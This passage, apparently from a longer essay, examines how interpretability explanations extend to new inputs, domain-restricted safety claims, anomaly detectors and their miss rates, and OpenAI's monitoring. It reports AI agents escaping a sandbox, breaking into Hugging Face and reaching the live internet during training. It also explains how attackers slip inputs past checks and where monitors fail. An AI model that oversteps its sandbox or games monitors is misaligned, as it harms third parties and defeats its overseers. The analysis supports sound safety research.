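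Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, uses a simple causal chain as an example. Suppose X causes Y in one population because X affects Z and Z affects Y. To confirm that the same chain exists in a second population, researchers would have to learn that X affects Z and Z affects Y there. They would then know that X affects Y in the second population without using evidence from the first.

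Steel's solution, comparative process tracing, is to compare only the stages where an important difference is likely. The best choice is a late stage through which every effect must pass, because a match there is evidence that the earlier stages also match. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons from mould that had caused cancer in rats but, by his account, not in mice. Scientists couldn't ethically expose people to test the effect, so they compared how rats, mice and humans process the poison. Mice detoxified it very effectively, in a way that rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as rat cells. Rats were therefore the better guide to humans, although nobody had traced the full process in people.

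Khosrowi objects that this works best for explaining effects that have already happened. Some people exposed to aflatoxins had developed liver cancer, so researchers could examine the late stages. When researchers want to predict an effect that nobody in the second population has yet experienced, they can find no trace of it at the late stages.

Neural networks avoid part of this difficulty. Researchers can run a network on any new input and examine every stage, and the only obstacle is that there are too many inputs to examine them all. Khosrowi also distinguishes differences in the values of variables from differences in the strength of their effects and in the structure of the mechanism. A network applies the same weights to every input, so two inputs differ only in values. However, a neuron that is inactive on one input and active on the other can make as much practical difference as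 a new connection would.

Comparative process tracing on a network would mean checking one late stage on a sample of new inputs. Huang and colleagues do something close to this in their counterfactual simulation, where they check for the expected intermediate result on a new prompt.

Steel's method also needs a stage that nothing can bypass, and transformers have few of these. Every component writes to the residual stream, so it can influence the answer without passing through the stage that researchers chose. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over, so the name movers can be bypassed. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* treats such redundancy as a general weakness of causal tests on networks.

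### Assuming that training favours one mechanism

Researchers sometimes rely instead on the assumption that training tends to produce a single simple mechanism for each task. If it does, an explanation that is simple and fits the domain would probably hold elsewhere too. The finished modular addition network best supports this assumption, since it learned one method from 30% of the pairs and applied it to all the others.

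But that result depended on weight decay or another form of regularisation, and other training methods can favour redundancy. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that GPT-2 small has backup name movers because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours networks with spare parts.

They also doubt that training would preserve two perfectly identical parts. Parts are more likely to look redundant when researchers study a narrow slice of the network's training data. If so, two heads that seem to do the same job on the name task may do different jobs on other text, so apparent redundancy is a reason to be careful about extending the explanation.

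Steel criticises a similar habit in biology of assuming that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, which he calls simple induction. Trott points out that this makes extrapolation look most justified when researchers know least, because they are unaware of any differences.

Researchers can test the assumption about training, rather than accept it by default, by training many copies of a network and counting how many use the same mechanism. The results for modular addition were mixed. Nanda and colleagues' main networks all used the Fourier algorithm, but many of Zhong and colleagues' networks did not even arrange the numbers in clean circles. Large language models cost too much to train for researchers to run this test on them routinely.

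## Safety claims restricted to a domain

Nobody can yet extend an explanation of a language model to every text the model might receive. Developers could instead claim that the network does not show a specific harmful behaviour on inputs from a stated domain. For example, they could claim that it does not reveal a customer's address when asked about a shop's products. The claim does not cover other inputs, so developers also have to keep those inputs out or detect them when they arrive.

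### What the claim assumes

To support such a claim with an explanation, developers need three premises:

1. The explanation covers everything that could lead to X on inputs in D.
2. The inputs the network receives belong to D, or a domain check detects those that don't.
3. The system handles detected inputs safely, for instance by refusing them or passing them to a person.

Most circuit explanations don't meet the first premise, because they describe only one task output. Wang and colleagues' circuit explains why "Mary" scores higher than "John". Suppose X is completing the sentence with an insult. Even if the circuit predicted the gap between the two names perfectly on all 15 templates, we would know nothing about the logit of any insult. A developer might run the network on those sentences and find that the claim is true, but the explanation would not be a reason to believe it.

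However, an explanation can leave out much of the network if the omitted parts can't cause X. As in the compact proofs, it is enough to show that the explained part puts the right name's logit above every insult's by more than the rest of the network could offset. Researchers can't yet prove such limits for large networks, so for now developers would have to estimate how often X happens inside D.

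### A bound on the failure rate

Let e be the failure rate on inputs in D, q the share of all inputs outside D, and m the share of those inputs that the domain check misses.

Inputs in D make up a share 1 − q of the total and fail at rate e. Missed inputs make up a share qm. The explanation doesn't cover them, so we have to assume that they all fail. Detected inputs cause no failures if the third premise holds. Therefore

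failure rate ≤ (1 − q)e + qm ≤ e + qm

Suppose developers run 30,000 random tests inside D without a failure, which gives 95% confidence that e is below 0.01%. If 1% of inputs fall outside D and the check misses 5% of these, qm is 0.05% and the bound on the total failure rate is 0.06%. A perfect explanation inside D would reduce e to zero and the bound to 0.05%. Halving the miss rate instead would reduce the bound to 0.035%, a reduction two and a half times as large.

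If the system also mishandles 1% of the detected inputs, the bound rises by almost another 0.01 percentage points.

Developers have to estimate all of these rates, and each estimate can be wrong. If the upper limits on e, q and m each hold with 95% confidence, the confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85%. The miss rate is the hardest to estimate, because developers need examples of inputs outside D to test the check on. If the check catches 100 out of 100 random examples, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3% of inputs from the same source. They learn little about kinds of outside input they didn't think to include.

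### Inputs chosen to cause failure

The calculation treats q and m as fixed, but an attacker can change both. An attacker who sends only inputs outside D makes q 100%. If each new input has an independent 5% chance of passing the check, the attacker has a better than even chance of getting one through within 14 attempts, and a 95% chance within 59. They can then send that input repeatedly, which makes m 100% for the inputs they send. The bound is then at least 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

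An attacker can also repeat a failing input from inside D, even if it was rare in the developers' tests. A claim about average behavior on D therefore gives no protection against this. To guarantee that an attacker can't cause X, developers need a domain claim that X never happens on inputs in D, and a check that catches every input outside D.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso take the stricter position that circuits used for guarantees or in safety-critical applications must describe the network's behaviour on all inputs, because adversarial attacks can find and exploit rare exceptions. Training can also find and exploit them without a human attacker. In their example, someone edits a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, to make it fit human values better. The model being trained may then discover a kind of answer for which the edit doesn't work. They acknowledge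 that this is speculative because nobody has yet built such safety measures from circuits.

Their standard is higher than necessary when the domain check is exact, because the explanation then only has to cover every input in D. It may also be too high when nobody gains from causing a failure and occasional failures do little harm. For such systems, the LessWrong commenter who defended explanations of typical behaviour with explicit conditions has a good case. Developers of these systems can use the average bound if they estimate q from real use and keep checking that it hasn't changed.

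### Domains that a program can check exactly

For the modular addition network, the domain check can be exact. A few lines of code can confirm that an input consists of two whole numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an equals sign, and reject anything else before the network runs. The check misses nothing, so m is 0. Running the network on every pair has already shown that it never gives a wrong sum, so e is also 0. The bound is then 0 for any value of q, even if an attacker chooses the inputs.

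A compact proof can replace running the network on every input. The cubic proof for the largest-of-four networks certified about 16 million of the 16.8 million possible sequences. A developer could define D as the certified sequences, store the cases the program checked, and look up each new sequence before running the network. The system would refuse about 5% of random sequences, but nobody could make it give a wrong answer.

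Developers can also use an explanation to work out what to check. The three-step account of the name task works only if one name occurs twice and the other once. A program with a list of names could count them in each prompt and catch every sentence that repeats both. But it would accept the sentences about kisses and necklaces, where the name circuit sometimes fails, because the explanation gives no reason to check the object. These sentences are in D as the developer defined it, so any failures on them count towards e.

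### Assistants and agents

For most of the domains that matter for a chat assistant, no simple program can check whether an input belongs to the domain. "Questions about cooking" has no exact boundary, and a cooking question can include a pasted recipe with unrelated instructions in the middle. Developers could allow only questions that follow fixed templates, but few people would want to use such an assistant. In practice they need a learned classifier, which misclassifies some inputs, and someone can search for those inputs.

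The problem is harder for an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Its input at each step includes the results of earlier tool calls, which neither the developer nor the user wrote. If each result has an independent 1% chance of taking the input outside D, the chance that at least one does is about 40% after 50 results and 63% after 100. The text that took the input outside D usually stays there for later steps. A value of q measured on short conversations can therefore be far too low for long tasks.

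OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The company attributes part of the risk to the model's persistence, which gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The failures may therefore be due to the length of the tasks as well as to unfamiliar inputs.

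Developers can restrict an agent's inputs by limiting what it can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommends training frontier models without live internet access, and describes sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), virtual machines and network barriers that enforce this. These measures mainly limit the damage a model can do, but they also limit what can enter its input. They can fail, however. In September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a model in training reached the live internet by exploiting an error in how the system looked up web addresses. A safety claim for "inputs available inside the sandbox" would have stopped applying at that moment because of the model's own actions.

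### Checking how the network handles an input

A domain check can examine the network's internal activity as well as the text. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center, 2022) proposes detecting when a network produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason.

In his example, a network predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Researchers start with a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there, and use the weights to explain why the network predicts a diamond in these cases. When the network predicts a diamond on a new input, they test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If a robber replaced the diamond with a fake between two frames of video, the predicted picture would be the same, but the original explanation, that the picture is stable because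 the diamond hasn't moved, would no longer apply.

The method applies to any measurable property of the network's output. It compares the property's value on a new input with its average over the trusted set, then measures how much of the difference comes from the normal mechanism. If the average is 10, the new value is 16, and the explanation accounts for 5 of the extra 6, the network is probably working as usual. If the explanation accounts for only 1, the system should flag the input.

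Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, so it can flag inputs that the network processes normally and miss harmless-looking ones that it processes abnormally. If Christiano's method worked, developers could define the domain D as the inputs that the network handles for the reasons they have explained. This would suit circuit explanations, because the surface features of a prompt don't reliably indicate which mechanism the network uses.

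Checking a model at run time is also easier than searching for every hidden mechanism, because the suspicious input is available. Christiano expects it to be radically easier to recognise a backdoor (a planted response to a secret trigger) when the trigger is present than to find it in advance. But his proposal did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and he saw a good chance that nobody could find the explanations it requires.

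### Detectors tested on quirky models

So far, researchers have mostly tested simpler detectors that don't require a full explanation. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced a way to test them using "quirky" models, which answer questions correctly when the prompt mentions Alice but follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The researchers fitted a detector using only Alice's easy questions, then measured how well it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones.

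The detector records the average and usual spread of certain internal readings on the trusted questions. It scores a new input by how far its readings are from the average, in units of that spread. For instance, if a reading averages 10 and typically varies by 2, a value of 16 is three units away. The full calculation, called the Mahalanobis distance, does this for many readings at once and accounts for which ones tend to vary together.

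In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) extended these tests to more detectors, using versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B they had trained to be quirky. They suspected that a detector could succeed just by detecting that the name was not Alice, so they used 16 names for each type of behaviour. They fitted the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-type names and tested them on hard questions with other names.

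The extra names made detection harder. In Mistral, a standard detector did no better on any task except modular addition, and often did much worse. Some of the earlier success therefore probably came from recognising a name, which would not help a developer who doesn't know what will trigger the unwanted behaviour.

The table gives results for four of the ten tasks. Each score is the chance that a detector rates a random Bob-type input as more anomalous than a random Alice-type input, so guessing gives 0.5.

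| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. The best detectors' scores are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers could identify which detectors were best only after seeing the test results. A developer would have to choose a detector before any anomaly had occurred.

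Some low scores are more informative than others. Scores for Llama were also close to 0.5 on three tasks not shown in the table, but Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two types of name on those tasks, so there was little to detect. In the population task, the right answers changed from "true" on the easy questions to "false" on the hard ones. This accidental shift may have made the detectors less accurate on Llama, though they still worked on Mistral. The sentiment task is the clearest failure, because the models had learned the faulty rule and the average detector still did no better than chance.

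A detector can also flag an input when nothing has gone wrong. Mistral did not properly learn the quirky behaviour for modular addition, yet the detectors separated the two types of prompt very well. On that task they must have picked up some difference between the prompts that hardly affected the answers. This counts as success at detecting departures from the trusted set, but a developer would get many false alarms.

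Johnston and colleagues also tested detectors that are closer to Christiano's idea. These replace the activations with estimates of how much ablating each attention head would change the answer. With the same scoring rule, they averaged 0.850 in Mistral, where activations averaged 0.846, and 0.730 in Llama, where activations averaged 0.762. They sometimes did slightly better than chance where the activations were useless, but simply combining the two did not help. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* likewise reports that no mechanistic method consistently outperformed methods that use only activations.

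Detectors did better when they could also use unlabelled test inputs. The best average score rose from 0.852 to 0.936 in Mistral and from 0.762 to 0.791 in Llama. This could help developers who improve their detector as they collect more inputs, but it is less useful for catching a dangerous behaviour the first time it happens.

### From detection scores to miss rates

These scores don't give the miss rate m, which depends on the alarm threshold developers choose. We can roughly convert the scores to m if we assume that the detector's scores for normal and anomalous inputs follow two bell curves of equal width.

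Under this assumption, a detector with a score of 0.85 misses about 80% of anomalous inputs if it raises false alarms on 1% of normal inputs, and about 57% if developers accept false alarms on 5%. To miss only 5% of anomalous inputs with a false alarm rate of 1%, as the earlier example would require, a detector needs a score of about 0.9975.

With q at 1% and e at 0.01%, a miss rate of 80% gives a bound of about 0.81%, compared with 1.01% without any domain check. A detector with a fairly good ranking score can therefore add very little to a safety claim. Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, so these figures only indicate the rough size of the problem.

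False alarms also limit how low developers can make m. If 990,000 of a million inputs belong to D, a check with a 1% false alarm rate and a 5% miss rate would raise 9,900 false alarms and catch 9,500 real departures, so about half of its alarms would be real. If only 0.01% of inputs were departures, the same check would catch 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, and reviewers might stop taking the alarms seriously.

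The counterfactual simulation method that Huang and colleagues tested is closer to a domain check based on a known mechanism, because it checks for the intermediate result that the explanation requires. Its score of 0.997 on the name task with foreign names would mean missing about 6% of wrong answers at a false alarm rate of 1%, again assuming that the scores follow bell curves. However, the method predicts whether an answer is correct, and a correct answer can still be harmful.

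Huang and colleagues also tried value probing, which takes less computation because it avoids rerunning the model on many familiar prompts. It reads the intermediate result directly and measures how clearly it falls into one of the expected categories, such as "first name" or "second name". It scored only 0.611 on the foreign names. Apparently, a clear intermediate result is much weaker evidence than a demonstration that the result still has its usual effect.

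Even that demonstration can miss errors. Huang and colleagues found some internal values in earlier layers that strongly affected the output but hardly predicted whether the model would answer correctly. They suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not its final answer is correct. A check on one step of a mechanism can therefore pass when a later step fails, so developers need to check the steps that are likely to go wrong.

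### Monitoring in use

OpenAI has begun monitoring its models' internal activity on a large scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect activity at every token a model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists these activation probes as the first of four automated layers, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. A human response comes last.

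This system looks for signs of X itself, such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to bypass safeguards, rather than checking whether inputs fall within D. Such a monitor can catch failures both inside and outside D, but only if they resemble something its designers anticipated. A domain check could complement it, because it needs no description of the failure and only has to detect that an input is unlike those the safety claim covers.

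Business Today reports how the system performed on two incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. In the September incident, the system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

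Two detections can't establish a miss rate, and OpenAI already knew about the July incident when it ran the replay. The times are also for the whole system, so they don't show how much the activation probes contributed.

Several layers of detection may miss fewer problems than one, but only if they make different mistakes. In the quirky models, Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and model layers, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between methods. They concluded that most of these detectors draw the same distinctions. OpenAI's layers of detection use more varied evidence, including the model's reasoning and tool use, so their errors may overlap less.

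Response times matter for the third premise. A program that guards the addition network can reject an input before the network runs, but an agent can do a lot in 15 or 30 minutes. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. That delay is safe only if the agent can't do irreversible harm in the meantime. According to the Alignment Research Center proposal, developers could respond to an anomaly by shutting the system down and retraining it, but in some high-stakes settings even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic, or nobody might be able to judge what the system should have done.

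### Mechanistic evidence in safety cases

Developers can combine these premises in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. A claim restricted to D fits the format because the stated context can serve as the domain. The case would need evidence for each premise, including an estimate of how often real use leaves that context.

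OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI's initial guidelines centre on alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They cover only reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour, not later deployment. The newspaper's list of recommendations includes cleaning up training data, penalising models that exploit flaws in tests, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor raises a priority alert. A developer can do all of this without knowing how the model computes its answers.

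By November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process and described several layers of protection meant to reduce reliance on any single safeguard. Its emphasis shifts from sandboxes and monitoring during training toward alignment and system-level controls once a model has broader access. This makes sense given the bound, because developers can tightly restrict a model's inputs in a sandbox but have much less control over what users and websites send it after release.

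In an approach like this, interpretability can be useful as one of several sources of evidence, even if it doesn't provide a guarantee. OpenAI has started to use it this way. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's announcement that four outside organisations would assess its models, "complementing our safety cases". One of them, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

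Another of the four, Apollo Research, will assess whether a model could secretly work against its developers. It has divided the question into four claims:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Demanding evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

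None of these claims specifies a mechanism. The second and third are about inputs the models have already received, so on their own they don't cover the inputs of a new deployment. The fourth is about a monitor's miss rate. If researchers knew which internal computation a model needs for subversion, they could look for it on each new input, even one unlike any in the evaluations. They would still have to establish the first premise, that the model has no other way to do it.
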